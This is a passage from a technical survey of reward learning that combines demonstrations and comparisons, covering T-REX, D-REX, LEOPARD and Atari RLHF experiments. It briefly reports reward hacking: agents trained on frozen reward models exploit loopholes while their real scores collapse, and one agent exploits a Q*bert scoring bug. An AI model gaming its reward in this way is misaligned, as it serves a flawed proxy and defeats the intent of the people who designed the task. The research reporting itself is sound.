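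The route the robot should take depends on all the candidates, not just the most probable one. The average weights are now 0.75 for speed and 1.25 for clearance, so B has an expected return of 1.25 and C has 1.20. A robot that maximizes the average reward will take B, even though the owner demonstrated C and said that C was better than B. At β = 1, the robot treats such answers as quite unreliable. If the owner independently gave the last answer again, B's expected return would fall to 1.04 and the robot would take C.

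As every β grows, the product becomes a set of constraints that keeps only the rewards under which each choice was the best available. Jeon and colleagues simulate such a case, in which a robot arm must trade off efficiency against its distance from a person and from a table. The designer begins with a hand-written reward that works in two training settings. Many other rewards produce the same behaviour there but different behaviour in two new settings. After the designer improves one trajectory and answers one comparison, every remaining reward produces the right behaviour in all four settings.

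### When the pieces are not independent

Multiplying the likelihoods requires conditional independence, which means that once the reward is known, one piece of feedback gives no further information about another. The pieces can still be related in the data, and they will usually agree because they depend on the same reward weights. A robot may also choose each question based on earlier answers, as long as the reply depends only on the question and the reward.

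Bıyık and colleagues assume that a person gives each demonstration without thinking about earlier ones and treats each question separately, but people don't always do this. Suppose the robot asks the owner about A and B, then immediately asks again, and the owner repeats the answer from memory. The robot multiplies by the same factor again, and "caution" rises from 0.533 to 0.695 although the robot has learned nothing new.

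An error common to both sources causes the same problem. An owner who misjudges where the laptop is may steer too wide and also prefer routes that pass too wide. The demonstrations and comparisons then agree, and multiplying their likelihoods counts that agreement as confirmation, so the second source does not help correct the error.

Jeon and colleagues examine a subtler case, in which the person decides what kind of feedback to give. Someone who switches a robot off when they could have nudged it onto another path has revealed something by not nudging it. Jeon and colleagues call this decision a meta-choice and give it its own rationality coefficient, $\beta_0$:

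$$P(\text{type } i \mid r) = \frac{\exp(\beta_0\, \bar{r}_i)}{\sum_j \exp(\beta_0\, \bar{r}_j)}$$

Here $\bar{r}_i$ is the expected return of the behaviour that results when the person gives feedback of type $i$. The likelihood of a piece of feedback is this probability multiplied by the usual probability of the choice within that type.

Jeon and colleagues tested the idea on simulated people who could correct a robot or switch it off as it crossed a grid containing lava. In one layout, every possible correction led through lava, so switching the robot off was strong evidence that lava was bad. A robot that took into account the person's choice of feedback type, the meta-choice, lost less return in new grids than one that did not, and its advantage grew with $\beta_0$. But when the simulated people picked the type at random, a robot that assumed they had picked it deliberately did badly.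 Jeon and colleagues conclude that it is safer to drop this assumption for people who choose poorly between types. The assumption isn't needed when the robot asks for one particular type of feedback, because the person doesn't choose the type.

### When the choice set is wrong

The options in a comparison are known, but the choice set for a demonstration has to be guessed. Suppose that route A needs a tight turn that the owner can't manage with the keyboard, and that the robot doesn't know this. The owner was really choosing between B, C and D, so choosing C is a sign that they care about speed, because it was the fastest route they could produce.

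With the right choice set, the demonstration gives probabilities of 0.452, 0.342 and 0.206, so "speed" is most probable instead of "balanced". Adding the two comparisons changes them to 0.216, 0.491 and 0.293, and route C has the highest expected return. The robot that wrongly assumed all four routes were possible takes B.

The comparisons need no correction here, because the owner can judge route A even though they cannot steer it. Enough comparisons would outweigh one misread demonstration. More demonstrations by the same owner would repeat the error, because none of them would include route A.

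### DemPref's starting belief

Bıyık and colleagues combine the two sources in a method called DemPref. It turns the demonstrations into a starting belief about the weights, then updates that belief with comparisons that the robot selects. They print the starting belief as

$$b^0(w) \propto \exp\left(\beta_D\, w \cdot \sum_{k=1}^{L} \Phi(\xi_k)\right) P(w)$$

where $\Phi(\xi_k)$ contains the feature totals of demonstration $k$, $L$ is the number of demonstrations and $\beta_D$ is their rationality coefficient. The formula comes from writing the probability of a demonstration as proportional to $\exp(\beta_D R_w(\xi))$. That is correct when one compares trajectories under fixed weights, because the normaliser is the same for all of them. The belief compares different weights, however, and the normaliser changes with the weights. The full formula divides by it once for every demonstration:

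$$b^0(w) \propto \frac{\exp\left(\beta_D\, w \cdot \sum_k \Phi(\xi_k)\right)}{Z(w)^L}\, P(w), \qquad Z(w) = \sum_{\xi} \exp\left(\beta_D\, w \cdot \Phi(\xi)\right)$$

Bıyık and colleagues include the denominator in their likelihood for comparisons, so the omission affects only the demonstrations. As in Ramachandran and Amir's formula, each of the three coffee candidates keeps a probability of one third, no matter how often the owner demonstrates C.

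A feature that is identical on every route causes the opposite problem. Suppose all four routes keep the cup upright, so this feature equals 1 on each. In the full formula its weight cancels, as it should. In the printed formula, each demonstration at $\beta_D = 1$ multiplies the odds of a weight of 1 over a weight of 0 by 2.7.

The omission often changes the result only slightly. If the owner demonstrates route A, the printed formula gives "speed" a probability of 67% and the full one gives it 62%. The omission has no effect if the normaliser is the same for every set of weights, as happens, for example, when the features of the available trajectories are spread evenly in all directions around zero and all the candidate weight vectors have the same length. A small $\beta_D$ also helps if the features are measured from the average of the available trajectories, because the error then shrinks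 faster than most of the evidence. A small $\beta_D$ alone is not enough, because it shrinks the evidence along with the error.

All this concerns the equations as printed. The software behind the experiments may compute the belief differently.

### How much weight each source gets

In a joint likelihood, the rationality coefficients determine how much each source counts. The table repeats the coffee calculation with three values of β for the demonstration, keeping β = 1 for the comparisons.

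| β for the demonstration | "Speed", "balanced", "caution" after the demonstration | After both comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.332, 0.336, 0.332 | 0.143, 0.432, 0.425 |
| 1 | 0.303, 0.394, 0.303 | 0.127, 0.495, 0.378 |
| 5 | 0.029, 0.941, 0.029 | 0.010, 0.960, 0.030 |

At β = 0.2 the demonstration has almost no effect, and at β = 5 it nearly decides between the reward functions before the owner has answered a question. The log-odds it gives for "balanced" over "speed" grow faster than β, from 0.01 at β = 0.2 to 0.26 at β = 1 and 3.5 at β = 5.

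With only one source of data, the formula contains β and the weights only as a product, so doubling β and halving every weight leaves the probabilities unchanged. With two sources, one coefficient can still be set to 1, but the ratio between the two coefficients affects the estimated reward.

Researchers have often set that ratio by hand. Bıyık and colleagues used 0.02 for demonstrations by default and an implicit 1 for comparisons. They raised the demonstration value to 0.2 in a simulation where the demonstration was free of human error. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) notes that earlier work usually left β out, which amounts to setting it to 1, or used one value for every kind of feedback. But steering a robot arm with a keyboard is much harder than choosing between two finished motions, so demonstrations are likely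 to be noisier.

Even when the two coefficients are equal, their common value affects which source is more useful. In simulations, Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations were the most informative feedback from highly rational people, but that comparisons were more informative when people were noisier. In the coffee example, starting from equal probabilities, a demonstration is expected to remove 0.22 bits of uncertainty at β = 1, and a comparison of A with B is expected to remove 0.32 bits. At β = 10, the demonstration is expected to remove 1.25 bits and the comparison 0.67. A noisy demonstrator often takes an uninformative route such as D, which a comparison can leave out.

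### Estimating β from calibration questions

Ghosal and colleagues estimate β by giving people a reward function and asking them to act on it. If $r'$ is the known reward and the person makes $m$ choices, the estimate is

$$\hat\beta = \arg\max_\beta \sum_{i=1}^{m} \left[\beta\, r'(c_i) - \ln \sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}_i} \exp\left(\beta\, r'(c)\right)\right]$$

where $r'(c)$ is the return of the behaviour that option $c$ stands for. Setting the derivative to zero shows what the fit does. It picks the β at which the model's expected return equals the return the person actually achieved. For example, suppose the coffee robot's owner is told to treat speed and clearance as equally important, with weights (1, 1), and demonstrates several routes. If the routes have an average return of 0.97, β is about 1. If the average is 1.10, β is about 4.

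The calculation is even simpler for comparisons. Suppose the known rewards of two routes differ by 1 and the owner picks the better one in 15 of 20 independent answers. The odds are 3, so β is ln 3, or about 1.1. The standard error is about 0.5, so this estimate is rough. Using pairs with a larger difference in reward can make the estimate more precise when β is low. If the owner got all 20 right, the estimated β would be infinite, for the same reason that unanimous comparisons give infinite score gaps, so the estimate needs a prior or an upper limit.

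Ghosal and colleagues tested calibration on simulated people in a 10 × 10 grid of coloured squares, where the unknown reward assigned a value to each of four colours. The feedback consisted of demonstrations, comparisons, or stopping the robot partway along its path. For each kind, they fitted β using five answers for each of four known rewards, then used five new answers to infer an unknown reward. The fitted values were off by 0.05 to 0.06 on average. With very noisy feedback, the fitted β led to much better behaviour than the default of 1, and did about as well as the true β.

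They then recruited seven people, who gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five assigned rewards. The researchers deliberately made the demonstrations hard by using controls that slipped. For each reward, they fitted β on data from the other four. The fitted β improved on the default for demonstrations and did no worse for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The gain was particularly large when the robot could choose whether to ask for a demonstration or a comparison. The 35 trials come from only seven people, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

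The main practical difficulty is that the person has to adopt someone else's reward. A driver can only roughly follow the instruction "treat speed and comfort as equally important", and any confusion about it will lower the estimated β. Ghosal and colleagues note that one could instead fit β on ordinary feedback, averaging over the unknown reward. That avoids the artificial task, but doubling β then has the same effect as doubling the weights, unless something else fixes the scale.

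### Too high or too low

In these simulations, assuming too high a β did much more harm than assuming too low a one. One reason is that a mistaken demonstration takes longer to correct when the assumed β is high. Suppose, as before, that an owner with "balanced" weights demonstrates route A by mistake. If the robot assumes β = 1 for the demonstration, the owner only has to choose C over A twice before "balanced" is again more probable than "speed". If it assumes β = 10, the owner has to do so four times.

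Ghosal and colleagues also offer a flawed proof that underestimating β is safe when people make no mistakes. It leaves out the normaliser, and the result doesn't hold in general. They argue that, without mistakes, the true reward has the highest likelihood at any assumed β. But an owner with weights (1.1, 0.9) who never errs will demonstrate C, and the weights (1, 1) make C more probable than the true weights do at every finite β above zero. Their advice to favour a low β is still reasonable, because it keeps the robot from becoming overconfident, and the simulations support it.

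The advice has limits, even in their own results. When the default β was too low, the robot behaved about as well as with the fitted one, but its estimates of the four colour values were less accurate. With several sources, setting one coefficient too low also gives the others too much influence. In one experiment, the simulated people had a β of 10 for comparisons and 0.1 for demonstrations. Using a default of 1 for both gave the more reliable comparisons too little weight and the demonstrations too much, so the robot chose worse questions.

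### When no value of β fits

People also make systematic errors, which the Boltzmann formula can only approximate. Ghosal and colleagues simulated myopic people who gave too little weight to later rewards, people who attended mainly to the most intense moment of an experience, and people who were too optimistic or pessimistic about how likely good outcomes were. Fitting β helped with the first two biases but not the third. When the first two were combined, using the default β lost 37% of the improvement over random behaviour that the true reward would have given, compared with 11% for the fitted β and 5% for a perfect model of the biases, though the standard errors were around ten percentage points.

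Part of the explanation is that the best-fitting β stayed about the same across rewards for myopic people, so a value learned in calibration carried over, but it varied for optimistic people. Some severe biases also made every candidate reward fit the behaviour about equally well, so no choice of β could recover the right reward.

Using the wrong model of how a person chooses can impair reward inference more than the person's bias does. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various biases and compared a robot that had the correct model of each bias with one that assumed Boltzmann-rational choice at β = 10. The difference between the two robots was much larger than the differences across biases for the robot with the correct model. In one example, a myopic person walks to a small nearby reward because they cannot see far enough ahead to notice a larger,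 more distant one. The robot that assumes Boltzmann-rational choice infers that the distant reward can't be much larger.

Biases of this kind are a good reason to collect both demonstrations and comparisons. Ghosal and colleagues observe that a person with false beliefs about how the robot moves will plan poor demonstrations, but that those beliefs don't affect how the person compares two finished trajectories. A separate β for each source, unlike a shared one, can reflect this difference.

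### How sensitive the reward is to the human model

No model of people will be exactly right, so it matters whether a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied this for demonstrations in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They measured model error as the KL divergence between the person's real action probabilities and the assumed ones, and reward error as the squared distance between the inferred reward parameters and the true ones.

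Hong and colleagues first show that, for any assumed model and any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, they can construct a person whose divergence from the model is arbitrarily small but whose inferred reward is badly wrong. The squared error exceeds half the largest possible value. This person's behavior matches the model except in tiny intervals around the exact actions in the data, which they are far more likely to take than the model predicts. The intervals are so narrow that they hardly affect the divergence, but they contain every action used to infer the reward. The researchers consider this unlikely in practice, because a real person's bias would have to line up with the data set.

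The second result gives an upper limit under a further assumption. If $\theta^*$ stands for the true reward parameters and $\tilde\theta$ for the inferred ones, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2\right] \le \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_s\left[D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s; \theta^*) \,\Vert\, \tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s; \theta^*)\right)\right]$$

where $\pi^*$ is the person's real behaviour, $\tilde\pi$ is the model of it, and the average is over the states $s$ that the person visits. The assumption is that the log-probability of every action, as a function of the reward parameters, curves downwards by at least $c$ in every direction. This excludes actions that become less attractive and then more attractive again as a parameter rises. Hong and colleagues show that even a simple 3 × 3 grid can violate the assumption, when moving up is the best action for low and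 high values of the parameter but not for those in between.

In the coffee example, suppose the owner has "balanced" weights and β = 1, but the robot assumes β = 2. With unlimited demonstrations, it will infer weights of (0.5, 0.5), half the true ones, for a squared error of 0.5. The divergence between the two models is only 0.045, but it still allows a sizeable error because the likelihood is nearly flat when both weights rise together. That flatness keeps $c$ at or below 0.057, so the limit on the squared error is no tighter than 1.6.

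This error does not affect the robot's route, since C is also best under (0.5, 0.5). Combining the demonstrations with comparisons can make the error worse. If the robot uses the right β for comparisons, the comparisons pull the weights towards their true size while the demonstrations pull them towards half of it. If the owner's weights are unequal, the combined estimate can also get the ratio between speed and clearance wrong.

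Hong and colleagues also relate the divergence to particular biases. If a person has false beliefs about what their actions do, the divergence is at most proportional to the size of the error in those beliefs. However, the constant of proportionality is at least 75,000 with the settings of their grid experiments, which had five actions, rewards of up to 3 and a discount of 2% per step. The result shows that the resulting error disappears as the beliefs become accurate, but gives little indication of how large it will be.

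Their experiments are more reassuring, because small divergences led to small errors in the reward in every case. In three grid worlds, simulated people either underestimated a 30% chance of slipping or cared too little about later rewards. In *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad, simulated people misjudged the power of the engines or were still learning to play.

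Hong and colleagues then collected games from ten people, who tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before they reached pads off to one side. The researchers trained one policy to imitate all ten, and used mixtures of this policy and near-optimal play as the robot's model of a person. The closer the model was to the imitation policy, the more accurately the robot inferred where the pad was.

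These tests were easier than most reward learning problems. Each one inferred a single number, the value of a goal or the position of a landing pad, and the analysis assumed the data determined a unique answer. The coffee robot has to infer a trade-off between two weights, where the likelihood can be steep in one direction and nearly flat in another. Pooling ten players into one policy also hides the differences between them, and a β or a bias fitted to the group may not describe any individual player.

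## Combining the two sources when the reward is a neural network

The joint likelihood includes a sum over everything the demonstrator could have done. The sum is easy to compute for four routes across a desk, but nobody can compute it exactly when a neural network scores video frames. Developers usually simplify the problem by training on the demonstrations first and the comparisons afterwards, turning the demonstrations into comparisons, or training a single network on both at once. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also describes projects that use each source for a different purpose, such as one to learn the objective and another to learn safety constraints.

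### Demonstrations first, then comparisons

Ibarz and colleagues used demonstrations to start the policy and comparisons to learn the reward. Their agent played Atari games by Q-learning, in which a network estimates $Q(o, a)$, the return from taking action $a$ after observing $o$. Training had six steps:

1. An expert plays a few games, and the agent learns to imitate them.
2. The agent plays, and the software stores its games.
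3. An annotator compares 500 pairs of 1.7-second clips from those games.
4. A reward model learns from the answers, using the same loss as Christiano and colleagues.
5. The agent trains on the demonstrations again, this time with rewards from the reward model.
6. The agent plays another 100,000 steps, the annotator compares new clips, and the reward model trains again. This step repeats 500 times.

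The imitation loss requires the expert's action $a_E$ to have a higher value than every other action by a margin of 1:

$$J_E = \max_a \left[Q(o, a) + m(a)\right] - Q(o, a_E)$$

Here $m(a)$ is 0 for the expert's action and 1 for any other. If the expert's action has a value of 3.0 and the best alternative 2.6, the loss is 3.6 − 3.0 = 0.6. This loss applies throughout training, so the demonstrations keep influencing the policy after the first step.

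In some runs, the software also used the demonstrations to label comparisons automatically. It paired each of the 1,000 clips from step 3 with a random clip of the expert's play and recorded the expert's clip as the better one. This added 1,000 comparisons that no person had to label.

In most runs, a program answered the questions by comparing the points scored in each clip. The full schedule had 6,800 answers, which would take a person about nine hours to give. The demonstrations took 12 to 84 minutes of play per game.

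| Game | Expert's average score | Comparisons only | Comparisons, demonstrations and automatic labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Hero | 71,023 | no gain from more answers | 35,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | no progress | 3,000 |
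| Private Eye | 72,415 | no progress | 52,000 |

Demonstrations helped most in games where random play rarely scores any points. In Q*bert, about 1,100 answers with demonstrations worked better than 6,800 without. A fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single game, brought a significant improvement, and half worked about as well as the full set. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that demonstrations typically halve the human time needed to reach a given score.

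"Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari" describes its agent, trained on both sources, as superhuman on Pong and Enduro, where it beat the expert's best scores of 0 and 803 points. But an agent trained on comparisons alone did equally well on Pong and better on Enduro, so the demonstrations do not explain either result.

Adding comparisons to demonstrations beat pure imitation on every game except Private Eye, where the comparisons severely hurt performance unless the agent also had the automatic labels. Those labels also helped on Hero and Montezuma's Revenge, but hurt on Breakout, where the expert never tunnelled behind the wall. Phasing out the imitation loss during training helped on Enduro, where the expert was weak, but hurt on Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

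Real annotators did better than the program only on Beamrider and did clearly worse on Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, although each result comes from a single run. In Montezuma's Revenge the annotator penalised deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout the annotator cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes gained by letting the ball past to get an easy hit on the restart.

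Ibarz and colleagues also froze the reward models from successful runs and trained new agents on them. On Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents found loopholes in the reward models, and their predicted reward rose sharply while their game scores collapsed. The researchers saw lasting failures of this kind only with frozen models. When the annotator kept answering questions, clips of the behaviour soon appeared among the comparisons, and the annotator's answers corrected the reward.

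### The same order in language models

Developers of language models also begin with demonstrations, by fine-tuning the model on human-written responses before they train a reward model. The demonstrations are not part of the reward model's loss. They affect the reward model only indirectly, because it often starts as a copy of the fine-tuned network and people compare responses that the network generated.

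Their direct effect is on the policy, because they shape the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in the KL penalty. Rearranging the earlier objective shows how this works:

$$R(x, y) = \left[r_\theta(x, y) + \lambda \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right] - \lambda \ln \pi(y \mid x)$$

The term $\lambda \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}$ works like a bonus for responses that resemble the demonstrations. At λ = 0.1, if one response is 100 times as likely as another under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, its bonus is 0.46 larger. The learned reward does not include this bonus, so a team that reuses the reward model to train a different policy loses the information from the demonstrations.

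A reward network can also train on the two sources one after the other. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, warn that the network may then forget what it learned only from the demonstrations. Suppose demonstrations have given the coffee robot weights of (1, 1), and its owner then prefers route B to route A in three of four comparisons. Training on those answers until the loss stops falling moves the weights to (0.45, 1.55), because the loss is lowest when B's return exceeds A's by ln 3. These four answers overwrite what the demonstrations implied about that gap, however many demonstrations there were. The sum of the weights stays at 2 because the comparisons don't depend on it, but a penalty on large weights would gradually erase that too.

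### Rankings that let a policy beat its demonstrators

Turning demonstrations into comparisons avoids the forgetting, because only one kind of data remains. T-REX (trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation) does this with demonstrations that somebody has ranked from worst to best. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, used 12 demonstrations per Atari game, which give 66 ordered pairs. They repeatedly picked a pair, cut a short snippet from each demonstration and labeled the snippet from the higher-ranked one as preferred. For most games, they trained a reward network on 6,000 snippet pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss, then used PPO to train a policy on the learned reward. The method needs only the video, not the demonstrator's actions.

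The 6,000 pairs contain much less human judgement than 6,000 separate comparisons would, because their labels come from a ranking of 12 games. Such a ranking has 12! possible orders, so it carries at most 29 bits. Some of the snippet labels are also wrong, since a bad game can include a good stretch.

In the coffee robot example, a ranking can help a policy beat its demonstrators. Suppose the owner demonstrates route D, with features (0, 0), and a slightly better route with features (0.3, 0.3), and ranks the second above the first. A robot that matches the average demonstration aims for (0.15, 0.15). The ranking implies that the two weights have a positive sum, so route C, at (0.6, 0.6), must be better than both demonstrations. However, this single ranking does not determine whether A or B would be better still. Weights of (2, −1) also fit the ranking, and a robot that learned them would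 choose A. If the owner actually has "caution" weights, A is worth 0 and the better demonstration 0.6, so the robot would do worse than its demonstrator.

In the Atari experiments, the demonstrations came from a partly trained program and were ranked by their true scores. T-REX beat the best demonstration on seven of eight games and more than doubled that demonstration's score on four. On Breakout it scored 221, against 32 for the best demonstration. On Hero it scored 0, against 13,235. These figures are for the best of three training runs, so a typical run would do worse.

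Brown and colleagues also tested less reliable rankings. On a simulated hopping robot, T-REX tolerated errors in up to about 15% of the pairs. For the Atari demonstrations, online workers compared each pair, with a majority vote of six workers. Their accuracy ranged from 59% to 88% depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the best demonstration on five of the eight games. With demonstrations by human beginners, ranked by score, it beat the best beginner on three of five games but failed on Montezuma's Revenge and Ms Pacman, which require navigating a maze. It also worked on simulated robots when a learning program's attempts were ranked in the order it produced them.

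The T-REX researchers contrast their 66 comparisons with the 3,400 answers they attribute to Ibarz and colleagues, but the scores they quote came from runs that used 6,800. T-REX scored higher than Ibarz and colleagues' method on Breakout, Q*bert and Seaquest, and lower on Beam Rider, Enduro, Pong and Hero. T-REX had much weaker demonstrations, but it learned from correct rankings of mostly complete games, while Ibarz and colleagues' annotators saw only short clips.

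Karimi and colleagues used T-REX for their surgical robot. The robot succeeded in five of seven trials on real bovine muscle. In the simulated tasks, they ranked the demonstrations using a hand-designed reward rather than surgeons' judgements, so the simulated results do not show how well the robot would learn from those judgements.

### Making the rankings automatically

D-REX (disturbance-based reward extrapolation) needs no human ranking. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, first train a policy to imitate the demonstrations. They then run it with increasing amounts of noise, replacing each action with a random one with probability ε. The method assumes that the policy performs worse with more noise, so it ranks every trajectory with less noise above every trajectory with more. For Atari, they use five noise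 levels and 20 trajectories at each, which gives 4,000 ordered pairs. T-REX then learns a reward function from these pairs.

A feature that becomes rarer as noise increases probably contributes to the reward, while one that is equally common at every noise level probably does not.

They also prove a condition under which the learned policy must beat the demonstrators, for a reward that is a weighted sum of features, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1:

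$$J(\pi^*) - J(D) > \epsilon_\Phi + \frac{2\,\epsilon_r}{1 - \gamma}$$

The left side is the gap between the best possible return and the demonstrators' average. On the right, $\epsilon_r$ is the largest error in the learned reward at any state, and $\epsilon_\Phi$ is the largest difference between the feature totals of the learned policy and those of the best one. The discount factor γ multiplies the weight given to reward at each successive step. Suppose γ is 0.99, the reward is off by at most 0.01 per step and $\epsilon_\Phi$ is zero. The demonstrators' average must then be more than 2 below the best return. Poor demonstrators are therefore easier to beat, if the method can still learn an accurate reward from them.

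D-REX beat the best demonstration on eight of nine tasks, again counting the best of three runs. On a simulated running robot, it scored 973, against 188 for the demonstration. On Q*bert, it exploited a known bug that gives almost unlimited points. On Pong, it scored −9.5, well below the demonstrators' average of 3.7. Since a robot or game character can often do well just by surviving, the researchers also trained agents that were rewarded with one point per time step. D-REX beat these agents on every game except Pong.

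*Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) objects that noise may not steadily lower performance in more complex tasks. It also notes that T-REX and D-REX both fix the reward before reinforcement learning starts, so the agent may reach states that the demonstrations never covered. Ibarz and colleagues' frozen models failed in this way.

A demonstrator's systematic errors are another problem for D-REX. If the coffee robot's owner always drifts towards the laptop, the imitating policy does too. Adding random actions may then keep the robot further from the laptop, and because D-REX ranks noisier trajectories lower, it would learn to penalise that clearance. A person ranking the same trajectories would probably notice that the noisier ones were safer.

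### One network, both losses

Adversarial imitation trains a classifier to tell the demonstrator's behaviour from the agent's. Adversarial imitation learning with preferences (AILP), which Taranovic and colleagues introduced in 2022, adds a loss for comparisons. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) adapts AILP to generate traffic for training a driving policy. Recorded traffic served as the demonstrations, and the driving policy's returns, not people, determined the preferences. The driving policy's crash rate averaged 0.291 over five runs, compared with 0.344 after training on replayed traffic and 0.378 with a generator that learned from one fixed set of preferences. The generator with fixed preferences also lacked AILP's updates, so the difference between 0.291 and 0.378 may not be due to the demonstrations.

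Brown, Ek and Mullins propose a more general method, LEOPARD, which treats all feedback as partial orderings. A partial ordering ranks some trajectories above others and leaves the remaining pairs unranked. A comparison is a partial ordering of just two items. For demonstrations, LEOPARD ranks each good one above everything the agent has done so far and each deliberately bad one below everything the agent has done so far. If someone has also ranked the demonstrations, LEOPARD adds those rankings to the ordering.

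For every trajectory $\xi_i$ in ordering $j$, LEOPARD computes the probability of choosing it over all the trajectories ranked below it:

$$P_{ij} = \frac{e^{\beta_j R_\theta(\xi_i)}}{e^{\beta_j R_\theta(\xi_i)} + \sum_{\xi_k \prec_j \xi_i} e^{\beta_j R_\theta(\xi_k)}}$$

The loss sums $-\ln P_{ij}$ over all trajectories and orderings and adds a penalty on abrupt changes in reward between steps. For a comparison, $P_{ij}$ is given by the Bradley-Terry model. For a demonstration, the sum in $P_{ij}$ covers only stored trajectories, so it can always be computed.

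The drawback is that the evidence from a demonstration depends on what the agent has tried. Suppose the coffee robot's owner demonstrates route C and the robot has taken only A and D. With β = 1, the likelihood of the demonstration is 0.28 under "speed", 0.47 under "balanced" and 0.62 under "caution", so the demonstration favors "caution". Once the robot has also taken B, the likelihoods are 0.26, 0.34 and 0.26, as in the full calculation, and the demonstration favors "balanced".

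LEOPARD scores each demonstration separately to prevent the network from rewarding one highly and neglecting the rest. If a simpler formula required only that the demonstrations as a group beat the agent's behaviour, the network could satisfy it by giving one demonstration a very high reward and the others less than the agent's worst attempts. The agent would then have no incentive to pass through the intermediate behaviour that the other demonstrations show.

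The researchers also prove that if the total loss is below ln 2 (about 0.69), the learned reward agrees with every ordering. This guarantee rarely applies to human data, because two contradictory answers about the same pair add at least 2 ln 2 (about 1.39) to the loss.

### How LEOPARD performed

Brown, Ek and Mullins tested LEOPARD on two simulated walking robots (Half Cheetah and Ant), Lunar Lander and Cliff Walking, a grid with a cliff along one edge. They ran every setting with 16 random seeds. With equal shares of comparisons and good demonstrations, LEOPARD beat AILP on all four tasks. It also beat a baseline that learned a reward from demonstrations and then adjusted it with comparisons. On Half Cheetah, LEOPARD scored 5,650, while this baseline scored at most 1,540 and AILP at most 25.

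The staged baseline did worse on Ant with both sources (−766 at best) than with demonstrations alone (1,780). Forgetting may explain part of this, but the combined setting also had half as many demonstrations. The researchers chose the amounts of feedback so that LEOPARD would do moderately well, which may have favoured it. The baseline also differs from the method of Ibarz and colleagues, which used demonstrations to train the policy directly, so the experiment does not show that LEOPARD would beat their method.

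The next table gives LEOPARD's final scores, with standard errors, for five mixtures of feedback. Each mixture divides a fixed budget, so adding one kind of feedback leaves less room for the others.

| Feedback | Half Cheetah | Cliff Walking | Lunar Lander | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 4,960 ± 574 | −252 ± 2 | −163 ± 20 | 1,510 ± 491 |
| Good demonstrations | 5,020 ± 555 | 580 ± 199 | −34 ± 26 | 3,000 ± 390 |
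| Comparisons and good demonstrations | 5,650 ± 386 | 670 ± 116 | −140 ± 50 | 2,630 ± 322 |
| Good and bad demonstrations | 2,870 ± 609 | 883 ± 79 | −169 ± 107 | 754 ± 339 |
| All three | 3,640 ± 603 | 514 ± 133 | −120 ± 11 | 1,580 ± 296 |

No mixture scored best on every task. The paper's text describes the full mixture as the best on Cliff Walking, but good and bad demonstrations together scored higher in its results. On three of the tasks, the gap between the top two mixtures is less than two standard errors, so the best mixture could change with new runs. On Lunar Lander, good demonstrations alone lead by about three standard errors. Combining comparisons with good demonstrations ranks first or second on three tasks and third on the other, so it is a sensible default. Using bad demonstrations is riskier. On Ant, replacing half of the good demonstrations with bad ones cut the score from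 3,000 to 754.

A program generated all of these comparisons, choosing each answer with its Bradley-Terry probability under the true reward. LEOPARD fits the same model, so the experiments show how well it works with the random errors that the model assumes, but not how well it works with answers from tired, inconsistent or biased people.

The other limitation is that the ordering is wrong once the agent outperforms its demonstrator. Suppose an owner with "balanced" weights demonstrates route A and the robot then discovers C, which is better. LEOPARD still ranks A above C. If the robot has taken C once, the demonstration favours "speed" over the owner's true "balanced" weights by a factor of 1.5. After ten trips along C the factor is 2.4, because every trip adds another term to the sum. The experiments were unlikely to reveal this problem, since the good demonstrations came from the best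 of several agents trained on the true reward. Ibarz and colleagues' automatic labels are safer because they rank the expert only above the agent's earliest play.

### Joint training for language models and more kinds of feedback

*Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment* (2024) trains the reward and the policy together instead of in the usual stages of language-model training. Unlike the Bayesian methods from robotics, its method does not need a reward that is linear in hand-picked features, or comparisons that the system selects as it learns.

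The formulas for the KL-penalised policy show how demonstrations can train a reward in this setting. If $\pi_r$ is the best policy for reward $r$, the log-likelihood of a human-written response $y_d$ has the gradient

$$\nabla \ln \pi_r(y_d \mid x) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\left(\nabla r(x, y_d) - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_r}\left[\nabla r(x, y)\right]\right)$$

Each step raises the reward of the human's response and lowers the rewards of the policy's responses. Adding the comparison loss gives a single objective for both sources. The demonstrations stop changing the reward once the policy's responses match them on average, whereas LEOPARD keeps ranking them above the policy's responses. The demonstrations can still limit the policy, because training on them also lowers the reward of policy responses that are better than the human's, unless the comparisons prevent this.

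Weights are harder to set by hand when there are more than two kinds of feedback. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* trains reward models on six kinds of simulated feedback and combines them in an ensemble. This avoids a joint loss, but the models' outputs must be put on a common scale before they can be averaged. *MAVRL* (2026) returns to a single Bayesian model with an explicit likelihood for each kind of feedback. It uses amortized variational inference, in which a network learns to output an approximate posterior without a long sampling run for each new data set. The paper reports that joint training improves reward recovery and makes policies more robust, with no need to balance the losses by hand. The balance then depends on how much noise each likelihood assumes in people's feedback.

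### Matching the approach to the data

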